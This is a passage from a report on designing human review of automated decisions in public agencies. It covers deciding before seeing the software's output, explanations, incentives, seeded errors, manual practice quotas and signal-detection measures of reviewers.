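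## Which review procedures make officials judge the case themselves?

Michigan's agency could have asked its examiners to decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation, and let them reject the recommendation without a manager's approval. Such details can affect how many errors an official catches, but laws on human review barely address them.

### Deciding before seeing the output

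An official who must record her own decision before seeing the software's has to open the file. If the two decisions differ, the screen shows both, so she doesn't have to go looking for the error.

A "cognitive forcing function", an idea from medicine, is a step that interrupts a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on decisions made with AI. In their study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. In one version, people answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

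| What participants saw | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| A suggestion with an explanation, at once | 8% | 56% |
| The same, with one of the three forcing steps | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a half-minute wait.

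The forcing step hardly changed accuracy across all questions, a quarter of which came with wrong suggestions. Its gain on those questions was offset by a loss when the AI was right, which by a rough calculation was about five points. If both effects held in an office whose software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the forcing step would lower accuracy by more than four points. The loss may be due to chance, and a trained official risks less by relying on her own judgment than people who were right 42 percent of the time unaided. The possible loss is still a reason to reserve the step for files on which the software often errs.

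Officials probably won't welcome a procedure that makes them judge the case themselves. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that chose its screen by a satisfaction survey could easily pick a bad one. People who enjoy mental effort gained more on the hardest measure, naming both the ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong. Their score rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the others' rose from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on naming the ingredient alone.

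A milder version gives officials only part of the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Participants received suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one or none, and the partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. In a benefits office, the screen might show which months of income the software used and leave the official to work out the amount.

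These experiments were short. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research on continued use, in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than tools that supported deliberation. That reliance then made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

The closest evidence from government comes from child-welfare staff in Allegheny and Douglas counties, who formed a view before looking at the risk score. The Douglas County teams hardly ever changed their view after seeing the score, which shows how the procedure can fail. If officials always keep their first answer, the agency has paid for software that has no effect on decisions. The procedure also leaves officials with most of the work that the software was supposed to save.

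### A summary on top of the file

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, gives caseworkers an AI summary at the start of a case. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the transparency record that the DBS published in October 2026 for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. When an employer or another body refers someone through the online portal, the tool reads the evidence and writes a summary with a citation for each point. The summary is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens the case.

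The caseworker makes the decision, and the record requires her to review the source material. She could read the evidence before the summary, but the procedure doesn't require that order, and starting with the summary is easier. About 16 caseworkers share roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three to four a day each. If this is their whole job, they have about two hours per case, so lack of time is a less likely cause of skipped reading here than in the Polish job centres.

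The tool automatically checks that its statements follow from the passages it retrieved. Illingworth points out that this check cannot reveal a passage the tool never retrieved. Suppose the software misses the page of a 60-page referral that contains a second allegation. Every sentence in the summary may be accurate and every citation may lead to the right page, and the caseworker closes the case. She would probably have a better chance of catching an invented allegation, because clicking its citation would expose it.

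The DBS lists over-reliance as a risk and, besides the required reading, proposes training, guidance, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these are all instructions to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair, because the quality checks could find omissions if the checker reads the file without the summary. But none of the measures changes what the caseworker sees first. The DBS had tried the tool on about 140 real cases before this stage, but Illingworth found no published figure for its accuracy. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) similarly objects that there was no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of asylum decisions.

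Reversing the order would add little work. According to the DBS guide to barring decisions, the first assessment looks for evidence that the person has engaged in relevant conduct or presents a risk of harm, and has worked, works or might work in the jobs the law covers. Caseworkers could record short answers to these questions before the summary appears. At three minutes a case, this would take each caseworker less than four hours a month. Reading the files would add no time, since the DBS already requires it. If the new order took much longer, the most likely reason would be that caseworkers had not been reading the files.

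### Making the check cheaper

Citations make a system's output quicker to check. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, argue that human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if the person can verify the system's output. They divide verifiability into how complicated the output is to check, how inclined the reviewer is to check it, and whether her circumstances allow it.

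Researchers measure the first of these by counting the steps in which a person acquires, transforms, interprets and uses information. To check a salary, an official has to find the payslip, convert weekly pay to monthly, decide which months the law counts and compare the result with the software's figure. If the software links to the payslip, the official still has to do the other three steps.

Shortening a check can also bring the official's interests closer to the agency's. In the earlier example, a check took six minutes and was worth 7.2 minutes to the agency but only 1.8 minutes to the official. Cutting it to five minutes would save the agency time, but the official would still rather skip it. She would want to do the check only if it took less than 1.8 minutes.

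People may follow a wrong instruction even when they could check it very quickly. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that told them what to do. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments, which were on the same screen, were always right. On average, they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

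The students were also steering, so they had little attention to spare. This fits the view that a good screen can't make up for bad circumstances. Hondrich and Ruschemeier go further, arguing that the weakest of the three parts limits the whole. They cite studies in which changing the system, the user or the setting affected automation bias. Those studies don't settle the matter, because if only the weakest part counted, improving either of the others would achieve nothing. Strength in one part may partly make up for weakness in another. Either way, better links probably won't help an agency much if its officials have three minutes per file.

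### When explanations make things worse

Explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice if reviewers take them as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine their content. An explanation that is correct except for the mistake can also have this effect.

In the meal experiment, the AI erred by overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave figures for the substitutes it proposed. A participant could catch the error by noticing that an ingredient on the plate, such as rice, was missing from the list, but only 8 percent of answers were right when the explanation appeared at once. Every group with AI had the explanation, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the suggestion. The result still suggests that an explanation like this does little to help people notice what the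 software has missed.

The same could happen with a benefit. Suppose a parent's pay has risen from €2,400 to €3,000 a month, and the benefit is 80 percent of pay. The software uses the old salary and grants €1,920, and its explanation shows this as 80 percent of €2,400. The arithmetic is right, and an official who checks it will feel that she has checked the decision. A useful explanation would give the date of the salary figure and mention the two later payslips that the software didn't use.

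A judge needs to know what a risk score leaves out so that she can consider it herself. Hondrich and Ruschemeier give the example of American judges who consulted COMPAS, software that scores the risk of reoffending, without knowing that the severity of the crime was not among its more than 130 inputs. The judges may therefore have also left severity out of their own assessment.

Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on generative AI. It reports that explanations designed to help people verify an answer reduce overreliance, as do first-person statements of uncertainty and an AI's critique of its own answer. An agency choosing software should therefore ask what an official can check with its explanations, and try them on some wrong outputs before buying.

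### Paying people to work out the answer

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people rely less on AI if they earn more by solving a case themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. A third of the images were about equally hard for people and the AI, a third were easier for the AI and a third were easier for people. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves.

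One group earned six pence for every correct answer. The second earned three pence, plus a three-pence bonus for a correct answer they had worked out themselves. The third earned three pence, plus a six-pence bonus available only on images where the AI was unsure. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 in every group.

| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct on all images | Correct where people usually beat the AI | Images completed |
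|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every correct answer | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but only the targeted one raised accuracy. The bonus on every image encouraged people to choose "solve" and then enter the AI's answer. The measured rate of this gaming is probably too high, because it would also count anyone who honestly worked out an image and agreed with the AI. But some participants said outright that they entered the AI's answer for the money.

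The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point overall gain as highly significant, but the effect size is tiny (d = 0.09), and in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The same is probably true of the gain on the images that people were better at. The change in reliance is large enough that these doubts don't apply to it.

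People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and completed fewer images. Their image counts and accuracy rates imply about 15.4 correct answers and 8.2 mistakes per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 and 9.1 under ordinary pay. Whether this is an improvement for an agency with a queue depends on how much worse a wrong decision is than a late one.

Most officials are salaried, and an agency rarely knows at once whether a decision is correct, but it can change how it counts work. If a monthly target treats every file alike, an official who spends ten minutes on a doubtful file falls behind. Counting a file as two when the software is unsure would make up for some of that time. The official should get this extra credit whether or not she overrides the software, because otherwise the agency would reward unnecessary overrides. The agency also has to check whether the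 software's confidence is accurate, because software that assigns high confidence to its mistakes would direct officials' effort to the wrong files.

### Making officials answerable

Telling officials that they will have to answer for their decisions costs less than paying a bonus, but the results are mixed. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported a similar result from flight simulations. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were accountable.

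Two other studies found less benefit from accountability. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested trained pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In *Check the box!* (2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They checked more when told that the system could make errors, but not when reminded that they were responsible for the choice. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants.

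A caseworker already knows that she is responsible, so reminding her of this gives her nothing to act on. With a warning about a specific error, such as "This software often uses last year's salary for people who have changed jobs", she knows where to look. The earlier finding that instructions don't prevent automation bias suggests that such warnings may have limited effect, but they take only seconds to read.

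It also matters whether officials must answer for their process or their results. A meta-analysis cited by Hondrich and Ruschemeier found that people did better on easier tasks when they were accountable for how they decided, and on harder tasks when they were accountable for the result. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) instead expected that having to justify the process would help people weigh several pieces of information but hinder judgements that depend on remembering similar cases. On either view, asking officials to justify their process suits a benefit calculation. It suits a child-abuse hotline less well, because an experienced worker may recognise a dangerous pattern that she can't easily put into words. Judging her by results would also be a problem, because some children come to harm after a sensible decision.

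### Who should have to write reasons?

Avola's Dutch caseworkers have to write a justification only when they disagree with the software. An agency could instead require reasons for agreeing, or for both agreeing and disagreeing. The accountability experiments did not compare these rules, so an agency has to choose mainly by what each rule makes easy for caseworkers to do.

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 files, the software is wrong in 20, and she catches 12 of the errors and makes no mistaken changes. Writing a reason takes her five minutes.

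| Reasons required for | Writing time | Which decision is less work? |
|---|---|---|
| Departures only | 1 hour | Agreeing |
| Agreements only | 82 hours | Departing |
| Both | 83 hours | Neither |

Requiring officials to give reasons only when they depart from the system's output adds little work because departures are rare, but it favours agreement, as with Avola. Requiring reasons only for agreement would give her an incentive to change correct decisions. Requiring reasons in both cases favours neither choice, but it nearly doubles the 100 hours needed to read the files at six minutes each, and officials would soon be pasting in the same paragraph.

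Asking for written reasons in a random 5 percent of agreements would cut the writing to about five hours. Agreeing would still be easier than disagreeing, since it would take her an average of 15 seconds of writing instead of five minutes. The sample is more useful for finding officials who can't explain a decision they have just made.

A short record for every file is probably the best compromise. The official records the document she based her decision on and the figure she took from it, whether or not she agrees with the software's recommendation. At half a minute per file, this takes a little over eight hours per 1,000 files. The record is harder to fake than a paragraph of explanation because the figure has to match the document. People whose claims she refuses or reduces need fuller reasons anyway, and she can write those regardless of what the software recommended.

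### Review work that people can keep up

All of these procedures require more effort, and officials who find the work pointless will look for ways around them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on groups of psychologists and computer scientists who had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors.

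The participants wanted to know what their job was and how the AI reached its grades, to make a real contribution, and to talk to other reviewers. Meeting these requests requires little technology. A reviewer who has 15 seconds per answer mainly needs fewer answers to review or more time for each one.

Tedious work can be a problem even when there isn't too much of it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the workload manageable but the work boring and tedious, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They rarely knew whether their comments had any effect.

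In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations and choose which to review, share interesting ones with colleagues, save some for later, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but their ratings of how connected the work made them feel mostly stayed the same or fell, even though they praised the sharing. These changes are only suggestive, because the study had eight people and about three weeks of the new software. It also didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught.

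The new screen could not solve two of the tutors' problems. Apart from the single update, the lecturer had not connected their comments to the assistant, so they still doubted that the comments mattered. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that he saw something as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. A benefits agency has a legal standard for most calculations, but its reviewers may be in the tutors' position when they have to judge, for example, whether someone had a good reason to miss an appointment.

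Public agencies need to limit officials' discretion over which files they review. Choosing their own cases made tutors' work more interesting, but an official who can choose may skip the long and unpleasant files, whose claimants need her attention as much as others do. She could instead choose the order of her files and spend an hour a week looking for a type of error she suspects, but still have to review every file assigned to her.

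Some tutors also found the work more rewarding because they learned from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that learning this way can weaken independent judgement. An official who learns the rules mainly from the software's explanations will share its mistakes.

### A benefit review, redesigned

In the case of the parent whose pay rose to €3,000, the existing screen shows the official "Eligible: €1,920 a month", a link to last year's tax record and a large "confirm" button. A proper check takes six minutes, and rejecting the amount requires a page of reasons and a manager's approval.

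On the new screen, the file opens with the reason it was sent to her: the claimant changed jobs in March, and the software often misses such changes. The documents follow in date order, including those the software did not use. She sees the two recent payslips, enters a monthly income of €3,000 and calculates a benefit of €2,400.

The software's result appears only after the official has done her own calculation. The screen shows the two calculations side by side and marks the first input on which they differ, so she can see that they differ on the salary and not the percentage. She enters the payslip and its figure, just as she would if she agreed with the software. She makes the final decision, and the new amount takes effect without a manager's approval. If she isn't sure which months count, she can send the question to a colleague, who answers it before seeing either result.

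The minutes in the table are assumptions, which an agency would have to replace with its own timings.

| Change | Part of readiness it protects | Average minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reason for review and the likely error | Noticing | +0.2 |
| Show all documents by date, with links to each figure | Knowledge | −1.5 |
| Have the official enter income and amount first | Practice and noticing | +2.0 |
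| Compare the two calculations, with five minutes to resolve a difference in one file in ten | Noticing and knowledge | +0.5 |
| Require the same short record for agreeing and departing | Authority | +0.5 |
| Drop the manager's approval and send one file in 50 to a colleague for ten minutes | Authority and knowledge | +0.2 |
| Spend half an hour a week on the outcomes of past decisions | Practice | +0.1 |

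Together the changes add two minutes to each review, bringing it to eight. An official who works 480 minutes a day can then handle 60 files instead of 80, so the agency has to lower her target. Otherwise she won't have the time that all the other changes require.

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong and each error causes 600 minutes of harm, two more minutes of review per file are justified only if the official catches about 77 percent of errors instead of 60. That is a large improvement to expect from a new screen. In the earlier example, 11 percent of decisions about people who had recently changed jobs were wrong. For those files, a rise from 60 to about 63 percent would be enough, so the agency should begin with them. If an official receives 160 files a day and 16 are of this kind, the longer review takes her about two hours.

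The agency also has to act on the corrections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the person who corrects single outputs from the people who monitor the whole system and can have it changed, and argues that an organisation must assign each role explicitly. If 20 officials correct the same outdated salary field, someone must be responsible for noticing this and getting the field fixed. The weekly half-hour can then include telling officials what their corrections changed, which the tutors mostly weren't told.

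The new procedure can fail too. A hurried official may type in any plausible amount to make the software's result appear, then accept that result. The agency could detect this by checking whether her first entries seldom match the payslips, or whether she nearly always abandons them. The screen also won't help if the new payslips are not in the file and the parent has confirmed last year's salary, as many Swedish applicants did. The official would then have to ask the employer or consult a more recent register, and the six-minute check did not allow time for that either.

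## How can an agency keep manual skill in practice and test it?

Officials who work out a benefit before seeing the software's figure get practice on every file they handle. They get no practice on the claims that the software settles alone, which are most of what staff would have to decide if it failed. An agency that wants staff to be able to decide these claims has to give them some to work through by hand, and then test whether they still do it well.

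### A random share of ordinary cases

Under a manual quota, the agency gives staff a random share of the cases that software could have settled and hides the software's result. An official decides each case from the case papers. The agency then compares the official's decision with the software's, and a second official resolves any difference before the claimant receives a notice.

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a month. Software settles 80,000, and 100 caseworkers handle the other 20,000. Each caseworker works 150 hours a month, which allows 45 minutes per claim. A quota of 1 percent of the software's claims would add 800 ordinary claims, or eight per caseworker. At half an hour each, these would take four hours a month, a little under 3 percent of a caseworker's time. No study seems to have measured how much practice a caseworker needs, so we can only guess whether eight claims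 a month are enough.

The quota also gives the agency a less biased estimate of how often its software is wrong. A reviewer's corrections leave out every error she failed to notice, but when officials decide claims without seeing the output, the agency can find errors by comparing their decisions with the software's. If the software was wrong on 16 of the 800 claims, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, and the true rate is probably between 1 and 3 percent.

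The agency has to choose files for manual processing at random, both for practice and for testing, because staff need practice with ordinary files as well as difficult ones. New caseworkers could reasonably take more than their share of the simplest claims, with a senior colleague correcting their work.

German tax offices have something close to a quota for manual review. Since 2017 they have been able to assess tax returns without an official. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that officials must check the returns that a risk management system identifies as risky. The German Fiscal Code also requires the system to pick enough cases at random for officials to examine in full, but it sets no number. The purpose of this rule is to find errors and evasion. An official who can see the software's result while examining a return gets less practice than one who has to work out the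 tax herself.

### Taking a task back for a while

An agency can also return a whole task to its staff for a set period. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a test of this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while software monitored the engine gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups left the gauges to the software throughout.

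All the groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes caught significantly more afterward. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so they had probably changed how they watched. During the manual period, they had to deal with every fault themselves, which may have reminded them how often gauges go wrong. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so nobody knows whether the improvement would have lasted a week.

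In the office with 100 caseworkers, ten could handle one type of benefit by hand for one day a month and decide about 150 claims that day. The office could not handle all its claims by hand even for a day, because the software settles about 4,000 per working day. Those would take 2,000 hours by hand, and the whole staff has 750 hours a day. Returning work only to people whose monitoring has slipped would use less time, but the agency would first need a way to measure their monitoring.

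Periods of manual practice are probably most useful where software does nearly all of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that automated different amounts of a control task. People had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid.

### Training on the system's failures

Letting people experience an automation failure in training works better than only warning them that one could happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft's air supply. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during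 training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had found.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second overlooked it, so one real miss had roughly the same effect as the training.

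At the end, the aid raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis. Training on missed alarms made no difference here, and 74 percent of all the students carried out the wrong repair. A fifth of these students had looked at all the readings that contradicted the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students practised with false diagnoses instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm.

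The groups were very small, and the test came straight after the training. Still, the pattern suggests that training on a single kind of failure is not enough. In a benefits office, one exercise could use a file that the software flagged for the wrong reason, and another could use a claim that it paid but should have flagged. The results also fit the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias, since failure training made people better at checking for problems when the aid gave no alert but did not stop them from following its bad advice.

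### Takeover drills and what pilots forget

A takeover drill tests whether staff can do the work without the decision software. Ten caseworkers might spend a day working through copies of closed claims and deciding each one again by hand. In some drills, they also lose access to one of the registers. An expert has already established the right answer to each claim. The agency records how many claims each person decides and how many they get wrong, and notes anything they needed but didn't have, such as a current table of benefit rates.

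Suppose the contingency plan assumes that each caseworker can decide 15 claims a day, but they average nine in the drill. In an outage, the 100 caseworkers would then decide 900 claims a day instead of 1,500, and the backlog would grow faster than planned. Knowing this, the agency can decide who gets paid first before thousands of people are waiting, when the choice is easier. A drill can also reveal a forgotten step, like the one AccComp's accountants learned about from the tax agency.

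Airlines have worried about this problem for longer than benefits agencies have. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned of an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when their workload was low. This is a kind of manual quota in which the pilot chooses the timing. Three years later, the US transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. An agency that recommends manual practice should therefore also record how often staff do it.

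Pilots retain some parts of manual flying better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

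After years of automation, caseworkers may still be able to calculate 80 percent of a salary but may have forgotten which register to consult first, or fail to notice that the register is out of date. A drill in which they only calculate the amount from a complete file would not test for these problems, so it should start with the claim as it arrives.

Practice also has limits that better training may not remove. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* that human attention may have a biological ceiling. They cite a review that found monitoring worsened within five to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear and other jobs. Those times do not apply directly to an official, who can pause between files. But the argument favours changing her daily work through quotas and returned tasks over telling her to concentrate. Sharpe and colleagues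 say researchers still need to compare job rotation and adaptive automation with training.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

An official can be well practised at deciding claims and still overlook the one wrong result in a long run of correct ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

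Real searches can involve even rarer targets. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it. The Swedish auditors' estimate of underpaid benefits comes to between four and five per 1,000 decisions, so the official's targets are about as rare as the radiologist's.

People who rarely find a target give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Most attempts to counter this have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Wolfe's group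 tried seven methods, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only one increased detection. That method, which inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done, also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tried a gentler version. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in a tenth of the 250 ordinary trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback. Scattering the extra trials worked about as well as putting them in one block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

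In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the extra trials helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. An agency that plants only outdated salaries may therefore make its officials better at finding those but not much more likely to notice a missing doctor's letter.

Feedback on ordinary cases can make people more likely to miss rare problems. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which people missed more rare hazards only if they received feedback. Repeated confirmation that they were right to report no hazard taught them not to expect one. An agency should therefore hesitate to tell officials after every file that the software was correct. However, all of these experiments used pictures that people search in seconds, and nobody seems to have repeated them with case files.

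### False threats in airport baggage

Seeded cases are test cases with known answers, placed among real ones. They let an agency expose officials to errors without making its software less reliable. Less reliable software would also keep officials alert, but it would harm claimants. Airports have used seeded cases for years through threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

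In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats also did better on the real ones. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in the share of fictional threats detected. An earlier study of baggage screeners found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

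This is good evidence that seeded cases can measure detection, but weaker evidence that they improve it. The screeners' average score rose over the four years, but they were also gaining experience and may have come to recognise the images. The airport had no comparison group without fictional threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 experiment, found that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people check each image. An agency that already has two officials examine a file independently may improve detection little by adding seeded cases, though they would still let it measure detection.

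Screeners found fictional threats more often than real ones. An agency therefore does best to treat the catch rate from seeded cases as an upper limit on the rate for real ones, and to use it to compare one year with the next.

### Why override rates mislead

Suppose software decides 2,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. Three offices each override 20 decisions, so all have an override rate of 1 percent.

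| Office | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Office A has corrected every wrong decision. Office B has as many as it would have had without reviewers, though different claimants now receive them. Office C has doubled its number of wrong decisions.

Such results depend on both a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, and her response bias, which is how readily she overrides when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

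The calculation uses the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs she overrides. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means she distinguishes better, and a higher c means she is more reluctant to override. Three reviewers given the same 2,000 cases might perform as follows.

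| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs reversed, of 1,980 | d′ | c | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 12 (60%) | 2 (0.1%) | 3.34 | 1.42 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 16 (80%) | 12 (0.6%) | 3.35 | 0.84 | 16 |
| More skilled | 16 (80%) | 2 (0.1%) | 3.93 | 1.12 | 6 |

The suspicious reviewer catches more errors than the reluctant one because she overrides more often, not because she is better at recognising them. Correct outputs are so common that even a small false-alarm rate spoils more decisions than the extra catches fix. She would score the same 80 percent as the skilled reviewer on a test made up only of planted errors.

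The remedy also depends on whether an official's bias or sensitivity has changed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people searching for rarer targets have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests a change in bias. An official who has become reluctant may still know the rules, so a refresher course would do little for her, but one whose sensitivity has fallen does need to relearn something. Becker and colleagues' results complicate this a little, because their eye tracking suggested that the extra trials worked by changing where people looked, without changing how much evidence they required.

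An agency can measure false alarms fairly easily, since an expert can redo the 20 overridden cases in a day or two. Missed errors take much more work to find because they are hidden among the 1,980 cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, so seeded errors help most with these. At airports, false alarms are the harder of the two to measure. Buser and colleagues could not calculate them because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

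### A test with 50 planted errors

Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong outputs among its officials' files over three months, and they catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent. A 95 percent interval, by the usual approximation, is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14,

or roughly 46 to 74 percent. The agency can conclude that its officials miss a substantial share of errors like these. If its public statements imply that human review catches nearly every mistake, it should change them.

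The agency can't conclude that checking every file is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a six-minute check, checking was worthwhile only if officials caught at least half of the errors, and the interval includes 50 percent. If they caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the estimate would still be 60 percent, but the interval would run from about 53 to 67 percent, so the agency could conclude that checking is worthwhile.

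The test is also too small to reveal gradual skill erosion. If officials caught 25 of 50 the next year, the drop of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 60 to 50 percent, the agency would need almost 400 planted errors each year. The agency therefore has a strong reason to start testing when the software arrives, before officials' skills have had time to decline.

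The result also cannot identify weak officials. If 25 people took part, each would meet only two planted errors, and missing both would mean very little. At the airport, it took about 100 tests per screener in the earlier years to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score can affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 tests per screener in half a year, depending on how easy the images had become.

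All these figures assume that each planted error is a separate trial and resembles the errors the software makes. Fifty copies of the outdated-salary problem would measure only how well officials find outdated salaries. The best source of planted errors is the software's past mistakes, including those claimants discovered on appeal, plus a few invented errors to cover failures that have not happened yet.

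### What practice and testing cost

A full programme for the office with 100 caseworkers might take the following time each month. The hours are assumptions that the agency would replace after a trial.

| Activity | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Manual quota of 800 claims at half an hour each | 400 |
| One type of benefit returned to ten caseworkers for a day | 75 |
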